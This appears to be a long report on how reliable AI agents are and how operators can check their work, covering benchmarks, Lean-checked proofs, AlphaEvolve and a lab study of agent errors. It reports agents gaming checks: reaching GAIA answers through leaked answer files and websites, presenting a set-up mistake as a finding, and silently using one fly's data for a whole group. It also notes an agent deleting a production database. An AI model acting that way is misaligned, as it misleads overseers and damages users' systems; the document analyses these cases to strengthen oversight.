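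Rewording the instructions harmed many of the models more than breaking the tools did. Most agents recovered from failed calls by retrying, but some lost accuracy when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different web search, and each later step then builds on that search.

### Calibration and discrimination

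Suppose two agents each propose ten schedule changes, and seven of each agent's changes work. The first agent states 70% confidence in all ten. It is perfectly calibrated, since it is right as often as it says, but the manager can't use its confidence to decide which changes to inspect. The second agent states 60% confidence in the seven good changes and 40% in the three bad ones. It is poorly calibrated, because the actual success rates for those two groups were 100% and 0%. But its discrimination between good and bad changes is perfect, so a manager who noticed the pattern could approve everything above 50% and inspect the rest.

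Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the agent was more confident in the success. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Calibration improved considerably in recent models, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench, where it remained weak. For most models on that benchmark, setting aside low-confidence answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

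That is a problem for an operator who wants to check fewer results. If the agent's confidence separated likely failures from likely successes, the operator could apply the inequality for when a check is worthwhile to each result separately. With discrimination near 0.5, the operator can use only the average failure rate. Confidence is also self-reported, so at best it can help an operator choose which results to verify.

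### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. The change is visible within Google's models alone. Each score below is an average across the two benchmarks on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
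|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Reliability lags behind accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest, because it had much less room to rise. The least accurate of the 15 agents has an overall reliability of 0.69, partly because consistent failure earns a high score. Between that agent and the most accurate one, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by 76% for accuracy and by about half for reliability.

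The predictability column, by contrast, makes progress look better than it was. It reports the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claims complete certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise its "predictability" just by solving more tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash solves 80% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81, but it would have scored about 0.84 by stating 80% confidence every time. Its score is 0.19 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its confidence is a worse guide to which tasks it will fail, with discrimination falling from 0.65 to 0.54.

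Consistency improved by 0.04 or 0.05 between these generations, while accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points. Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. If they are right, some of the inconsistency comes from the same ability to find new approaches that makes agents useful.

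The newest models on the scoreboard are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It does not include models from late 2026.

### When variation helps and when it harms

Whether an operator should want consistency depends on how each result is used. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each try has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.4⁵), but about an 8% chance of succeeding all five times (0.6⁵).

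The 99% chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is useful when there is a way to identify a successful run. For example, the manager could have the agent plan the van routes five times, discard any plan that misses an address, and use the shortest of the others. If every run takes effect, as when an agent answers five customers who each want a refund and nobody reviews the payments, the relevant figure is the 8% chance that all five runs succeed.

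Here are the two agents from the start of this section again, each with five tries per task:

| Agent | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the same six tasks in ten | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% | 0.23 |

The second agent's outcome consistency averages 0.23. A task with three successes in five tries scores only 0.04, but on some tasks four or five tries happen to have the same outcome, which raises the average. An operator with a good checker should choose this agent despite its much lower consistency. Without a checker, the first agent is better, because the operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

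The 99% figure also depends on the checker making no mistakes. Suppose it accepts every good result but also accepts one bad result in five, and the manager uses the first result that passes. Then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88%, of the results that pass will be good. Allowing more tries doesn't raise that figure. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, as it might on a problem nobody has solved, only 21% of the results that pass will be good. For 95% of them to be good, the checker could accept no more than about one bad result in 360. A search for rare results therefore needs a far stricter check than routine work does, even with the same agent.

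Tries may not be independent either. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gave the wrong combined rate. Five copies that share a weakness will produce at least one success less often than the 99% expected from independent tries, and all five will succeed more often than the expected 8%.

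Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use. For open-ended creative work, they suggest leaving the two metrics for similar steps out of the total. They add that training for consistency may conflict with the exploration an agent needs to discover new strategies. This is plausible, but none of their twelve metrics measures whether a result is new, so the experiment doesn't show whether making an agent more consistent would reduce novelty, or by how much.

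Their advice to operators makes the same distinction. If a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is a nuisance, and programmers have widely adopted coding assistants that they use this way. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

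Evidence on late-2026 models comes from a simpler test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, which vary a single question by changing names, order or layout. The models had no tools and answered in a single turn, so the results apply to the models that agents use rather than to agents carrying out tasks.

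Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four runs each, a total of sixteen answers. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they would get all sixteen answers right for an estimated 85.8% of families on average.

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen in a family |
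|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varies when a question is repeated. Its scores for "at least one of four" and "all four" differ by only 0.4 percentage points, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time, much like the agent that always solves the same tasks. If its errors had been random, it would have answered all sixteen correctly in about 70% of families. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two scores differ by 31 points. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the sixteen-answer score came from questions a model always failed and half from questions it sometimes failed.

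An operator can plan around fixed errors only after finding them, which is hard. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family, it usually failed only one question and answered the other three correctly in all six runs. An operator who tests one version of a question therefore learns little about how the model will do on the next. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three questions produced only 11 wrong answers in total. Checking the answer with a second model from another company would often have confirmed the mistake.

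An operator's own sense of difficulty doesn't help much in predicting an agent's mistakes either. People did worst on the kinds of question that models answered best, such as logical deduction, and did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weak. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors in reading an image. A manager who has seen an agent do hard arithmetic well has learned little about whether it can count pallets in a photograph.

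Operators can gain some consistency by using more computing time. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its sixteen-answer score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, although it could already solve nearly every family at least once. The score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

These error rates are higher than they would be on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. The exam has no human score for sixteen answers in a row, but a person would probably have failed many families too. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models get on a single try.

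### Real work, graded by hand

Most agents do longer and less tidy work than this. In its October round of tests, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

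Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), averaging 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye don't regard this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

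In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have seen an unexpected result, and would have had to look at the runs to discover that it came from a mistake in the set-up.

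Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Usually succeeding is good enough for this task because anyone can look at a chart before publishing it.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a round with six newer models, none of which met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an operator choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. Under hand grading, however, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

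On Humanity's First Exam the order is reversed, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by almost 19 points in the sixteen-answer score. The two tests differ in too many ways to say why. The exam relies heavily on pictures, and Epoch uses so few tasks that a couple of poor results could account for much of a 17-point gap. Still, the model that was steadier on short questions was clearly worse at this office work, so an operator can't assume that a model that is steady on one will do well on the other.

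### Where laboratory tests run out

Such tests can easily miss rare, serious failures. Five runs of 26 customer-service tasks make 130 runs. An agent that did something disastrous once in 1,300 runs, which is roughly the break-even rate for checking when an uncaught failure costs 20,000, would have about a 90% chance of completing all 130 without doing so. Rabanser and colleagues believe that their safety metrics could have given early warning of real failures, such as when an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. They reached that view by matching metrics to incidents that had already happened, which is easier than predicting new ones.

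Test results also go out of date with each update, as with the manager's February record of how the agent handles snow. Pan and colleagues argue that an operator should then retest the affected parts. In open-ended work, the task changes too. A manager can test an agent on last winter's orders, but the agent may face a strike or a new product line next winter.

A correct answer may not show that the agent did the work. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA runs, it found three ways for agents to reach the official answers: a file in a folder the agent could open, file paths that contained the benchmark's name, and websites with copies of the answers, which agents had in many cases visited directly. The team closed these routes before publishing the final results. Nobody had foreseen them, and runs that used them would have counted as successes on accuracy alone. Pan and colleagues would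 count such runs as failures if the process was unacceptable, but someone has to read a run's records to find that out.

Above all, each of these tests needs someone who already knows what a good result looks like. GAIA and Humanity's First Exam have reference answers, and Epoch has staff who do the same work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an agent's freelance projects with those of a paid professional. But the people who write answer keys make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 52.8% and a predictability score of 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, compared with 71.8% and 0.78 on the 26 tasks without known errors. At least some of its apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key, which led graders to mark it wrong when it was confident and right. There is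 no answer key for a result that no one could have produced or can judge unaided, so a tester who sees an agent disagree with the experts has no score to show which of them is mistaken.

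## Discoveries nobody foresaw, and how they were checked

Since 2025, operators have accepted several results from AI systems because they could check them without already knowing the answer. These checks vary greatly in strength. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but a set of tests covers only the cases it contains, an experiment measures only a few properties of a few samples, and a panel of experts relies only on its members' judgement.

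### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line with real part 1/2, apart from some "trivial" ones that mathematicians already understand. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this limits as tightly as possible how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from the expected number.

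On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He released no paper with it, and he chose not to post a prose version of more than 250,000 pages.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the surprise was the proof and its timing. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus were that the problem would be solved in about 2035, and as late as July they were for the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many forecasters don't update their numbers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Claude didn't expect it either. When someone asked it how likely an effort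 of this kind was to succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

Anthropic did not foresee it either. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described a failed attempt on the hypothesis in which Claude accidentally produced a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

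Alpöge steered the work towards an analogy with a simpler problem, and only then, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The later steps use a part of number theory that he says he has not mastered. He had not foreseen how the proof would go, and he could not have produced or judged it without help.

### Why 17 million unread lines can be relied on

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. It has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

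In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Suppose one line of a proof states that a number is positive because it is the square of another number. The kernel looks up the theorem about squares, which applies only if the other number isn't zero, and requires a proof that it isn't. If that proof is missing, the kernel rejects the line and everything that depends on it. The check doesn't depend on how plausible the line looks or on who or what wrote it.

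Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of Alpöge's code compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. A second kernel, which a different programmer had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors. A person reading the code at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 24 years to finish, while computers got through it in about a day.

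Most results used to take too much work to check by machine. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An operator can now ask an agent for both a result and a machine-checkable version of it. The agent does most of the extra work, and the operator can check the result without having to trust the agent.

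### What people must still confirm

The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement in the file, but someone has to make sure that this statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the definition lets the numbers be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would be worse, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of something worthless.

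*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project in which people wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis well before the proof existed. The statement is short and is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. For every complex number s where the zeta function is zero, if s is not one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement has to exclude 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. Checking a statement mostly means examining details like this one.

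*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers next put the statement of the hypothesis in its own file, used two separate tools to compare it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and found an exact match. Since other people had fixed the statement in advance, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit what they were able to prove.

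The checks on other results are weaker. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof takes up thousands of pages. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume so.

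An author can also add an unproved assumption, either by mistake or to cheat. For example, if a file includes the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, proving it takes one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses, and Rubinstein found only the three standard ones on which nearly all mathematics in Lean relies.

The kernel itself can also have bugs. In July 2026 a programmer, Ramana Kumar, published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the error to a missing check in the kernel. The independent kernel nanoda did make that check, but a week-old copy of it had an unrelated bug that also let the false proof through.

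Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, thought the Collatz episode suggested that second checkers are hardly worth the effort. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura cited several. After the episode, a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialized in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the second checker nanoda caught every one it found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that someone had believed, so Paulson's remark still holds for ordinary use. But the search shows that two kernels tend to have different bugs, and a false proof has to pass both.

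*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker from Lean's developers that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. A second checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which guards against faults in the software that runs con-leche. The Riemann proof passed both, as well as Lean's own kernel and several checkers built by outsiders. All of them worked on an exported copy that could not run any code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could have interfered with the checks.

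Claude, which found the Riemann proof, also wrote the checker con-leche and its consistency proof, under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Relying on con-leche alone would therefore have meant relying partly on the agent being checked. However, Lean's own kernel had verified con-leche's consistency proof, and nanoda, another checker, was older and written by someone else. The worry that an agent might exploit a kernel bug to avoid the work of a real proof is also only theoretical so far. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

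### Programs scored by other programs

Most results that an operator wants have no formal proof, but many can be measured. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind system that relies on such measurements. The operator supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. Language models propose changes to the starting program, the scorer runs each variant, and the models build on the better ones in the next round. Nobody has to predict or approve a change, because bad ones get low scores and are dropped.

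One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries was a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and a method from 1969, applied twice, takes 49. Anyone can expand AlphaEvolve's formulas and confirm that they give the right product for all possible numbers, so this particular check is as good as a proof.

AlphaEvolve also found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The team scored candidates in a simulation of past workloads, tested the winner on more recent ones, and then put it into use, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These tests can't prove that the rule will suit next year's jobs, but engineers can read it and predict what it will do, which was one of the team's reasons for preferring it to a neural network. Although the search was unpredictable, it produced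 an ordinary program with fixed steps. An operator who worries about handing daily decisions to an agent can sometimes have the agent write such a program instead, and then switch the agent off.

A port, which moves a program from one programming language to another, can be checked against an even better reference, because the old program still runs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude ported Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines. If the Rust version is about as long, Claude produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. Someone reading a line every ten seconds would get through fewer than 3,000 in eight hours. No single supervisor could have read it all, so confidence in a port this large has to come mainly from running it.

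Tests of a program are much weaker evidence than a proof, which covers every input rather than only the ones tried. If a program passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from real use, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a program that runs a million times a day could still fail 300 times a day. Programmers also write real test suites around the cases they thought of and the bugs they have already had, rather than sampling at random, so the tests may miss a new kind of mistake.

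Test suites rarely cover some properties. A port can return the right answers and still use more memory each hour until it crashes, or be vulnerable to input that only an attacker would send. It can be hard for the next programmer to change. It may also copy a bug from the original, which comparing the two programs will not reveal. Rust fills one of these gaps because its compiler rejects several common kinds of memory error, except in code marked as unsafe, and this check is closer to a proof than to a test.

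An agent may also find gaps in the tests. Trying thousands of candidates against one scorer also searches for the scorer's weak points, and some results score highly by a method the operator would never have accepted.

### Proteins that had to work in a test tube

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a news report in *Nature*.

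A single untested design would fail almost nine times in ten, but a laboratory can make and test many designs at once. If each had an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 40 would contain at least one that binds about 99% of the time. Laboratory tests therefore did much of the selecting, and nobody needed to know beforehand which designs would succeed. Specialized biology models also helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% doesn't measure what GPT-6.2 can do alone.

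An experiment costs more than running a program and establishes less. Each protein takes materials and days of work, which limits how many failures the operator can accept. The measurement is also noisy. If the test wrongly reported binding for 2% of the designs that don't bind, about one apparent success in seven would be false, so a careful laboratory repeats the test on the designs that appeared to bind. Even a confirmed result leaves most of a drug developer's questions open, because a protein that binds its target in a test tube may also bind to other things, break down in the body or do nothing useful once attached.

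### Results that experts had to judge

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of this, which solves half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans noted in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

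A computer had checked this proof too. But software can't decide whether a formal definition captures what physicists mean by a quantum theory, and Mathlib had no short statement that specialists had vetted years earlier. A committee of five outside experts therefore had to read the definitions and argue about them, and it accepted the result in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker could not have detected this problem, because it tests only whether a proof is valid, which doesn't depend on who had the ideas.

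Expert judgement can assess things that no other check can, but it is also the check most likely to be wrong when a result is strange, because experts learned from results that people had produced. The best-known example is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. By AlphaGo's own estimate, a human would have played its 37th move in the second game about one time in 10,000. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players came to regard the move as brilliant.

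Winning the second game, which lasted over 200 moves, is fairly weak evidence that any single move was good, though later study of the position supported AlphaGo's unusual move. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo again played several moves that looked like blunders, but these really were blunders, and it lost. Experts who had learned from the second game to trust the program's odd moves would have been wrong in the fourth. They could distinguish the good odd moves from the bad ones only by seeing how play continued.

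### Cheap checks in place of foresight

Delegation theory's formula for when checking is worthwhile explains why operators in these cases didn't need to foresee which attempt would work, or how. If a check catches every failure and never rejects good work, the formula no longer needs a term for damage from uncaught failures. An attempt is then worth making whenever pV > s + c, where p is the chance of success, V the value of a good result, s the cost of the search and c the cost of the check. With V at 2,000, s at 9 and c at 1, an agent is worth running if it succeeds more than once in 200 tries.

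As with repeated tries at a single task, much depends on the check being nearly perfect. If it lets through one failure in 100, and each of those costs 20,000, then failed tries cost an average of 200 each on top of the search. The agent then has to succeed about once in ten tries to be worth running. Such long shots are therefore reasonable when the check is a formal proof, but not when it is a quick look by a tired expert.

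The person in charge may need to know very little about the subject. *Anthropic挑战黎曼猜想失败，但意外刷新一项数学纪录* (张, 2026), a news report on Claude's August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, describes how Sumner, who had also supervised the Bun port and is not a mathematician, set the goal and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. Sumner told it to try again and kept encouraging it. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself and arrived at the 67.2% bound.

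Claude had its copies review the argument and look for counterexamples, which was sensible but still meant the agent was checking its own work. The independent checks came afterwards. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside specialists examined it at short notice, and Claude supplied a formal proof that a machine could check. Sumner could not have judged the result without these checks.

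The 650 failures also did no harm, because a wrong idea about the zeta function wastes only some computing time. If the warehouse manager let an agent try 650 bad schedules on real customers, the failures would drive customers away. Searching blindly for good results requires a safe place to fail, such as a simulator, a sandbox or a laboratory bench, and a final check that takes little time or effort.

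Many results fail one of these conditions. The shorter van routes meet all of them, but the plan for winter stock meets none, because the only reliable way to check it is to use it for a winter, which affects the whole warehouse at once.

### Checked but not understood

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026), a signatory, introduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they objected that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding. They did not dispute that AI could solve major open problems.

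Famous open problems have usually been useful because solving them took a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that idea, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies treat the number of solved problems as a score, they may collect answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and without the ideas. The medallists also complained that companies had rushed to announce some solutions before working out what was new in them or citing earlier work. The Yang–Mills committee made the same complaint two months later.

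Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thought the objection would become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen pointed out that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed many times. No one person can fully absorb the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which many people wrote over decades. Interpreting an AI system's results may take a whole community, but mathematicians have done that for human work too.

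Some evidence already supports this reply. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein's team ran the shorter version through six kernels, and all six accepted it. In another case, OpenAI's AI found a much faster method for multiplying very large matrices in October, and outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

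The matrix example is better because people outside the company had to understand the method well enough to prove it again. The shorter Riemann proof is still computer code, and the same company and model wrote it. Rubinstein has been drafting an explanation in the style of ordinary number theory, with the help of three AI models. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proved outright. Mathematicians could be certain of the theorem that week, but nobody had a complete, human-readable explanation of why it is true.

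An operator who only wants to use a theorem hardly needs to understand it, because it stays true either way. Most other results can stop holding when conditions change. Suppose an agent's new shelf positions for 9,000 items cut picking times for a month, and nobody knows why. When the range of products changes in spring, the manager can't tell whether the layout will still work and has to test it again. People who understand why a result holds can tell when it will stop holding, so understanding is more useful for the warehouse layout than for a proof. But the warehouse has no equivalent of the community of mathematicians who work to explain a proof.

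### The attempts nobody announced

All these cases are successes, and companies choose which ones to announce, so nobody can work out from the announcements how often an agent will find something. An operator needs that probability, p, to decide whether a search is worth its cost. The selection doesn't make the results any less sound, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid after a million secret failures.

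The Riemann hypothesis is less open than most results to the suspicion that AI solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it, which a sceptic could reasonably raise about earlier results. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says this was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. That rules out choosing the target after the event, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed along the way or what they cost.

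A few sources report their failures. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. The protein designs missed their targets about 89% of the time, and the August bound came only after 650 failed ideas. These rates differ so much that an operator with a new kind of problem can't use any of them as an estimate and will have to count its own attempts, including the failures.

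The published record also overrepresents fields where results are easy to check. A company can announce a theorem or a faster program the day after finding it, because others can confirm it within hours. An equally good and surprising business strategy would take years to evaluate, and by then few people could say how much of the outcome was due to the strategy. A run of verified discoveries in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that an agent's surprises are usually good. Checks separated the good results from the bad, and most of what agents do at work has no check of that quality.

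## How well people and other agents check an agent's work

Most of what agents produce comes with no formal proof, so someone has to check it and decide whether to rely on it. In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, in which Passi and Singh describe how hard this was in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there turn ordinary lab work into tasks for testing agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

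### One fly in place of the group

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. A camera had recorded a group of flies as the light went on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The scientists expected the agent to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then to average those figures across the group.

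The agent returned a file with numbers within the team's tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. Then they checked its steps and found that it had skipped the averages for each fly, picked one fly with a lot of labelled data, and used that fly's data for all the others. By chance, this fly moved at about the group's average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

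The method matters even when the result is correct. Suppose five flies speed up by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 4, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 4. In the next experiment, the third fly might not react, and the same shortcut would give 0. The shortcut also hides how much the flies differ, and a biologist would interpret the result differently if all five had sped up by 4.

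The team could have caught this from the numbers alone by running the agent on ten experiments, since one fly is unlikely to match the average every time. But that requires ten known answers, and a scientist who gives an agent a new experiment has none. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. The fly case supports this for work where the method is part of the result. The claim doesn't hold for everything agents produce, because anyone can check a formal proof without knowing how the agent found it.

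### A shift of one frame

Ryo also described an error that someone can miss even while looking at the chart. In another task, the agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. It calculates the leg tip's speed from its position, smooths out the noise, and labels every moment above a threshold speed as swing. These labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking, so the agent takes the walking periods from a second file and matches the two files frame by frame.

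The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB, another language common in laboratories, numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label can end up one frame away from the movement it describes. The program still runs without an error message, and the chart looks plausible.

Ryo has a quick check for this kind of analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the chart should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, the agent has probably plotted the wrong data. The check does not reveal the one-frame shift, though, because the legs still alternate when the labels are in the wrong place.

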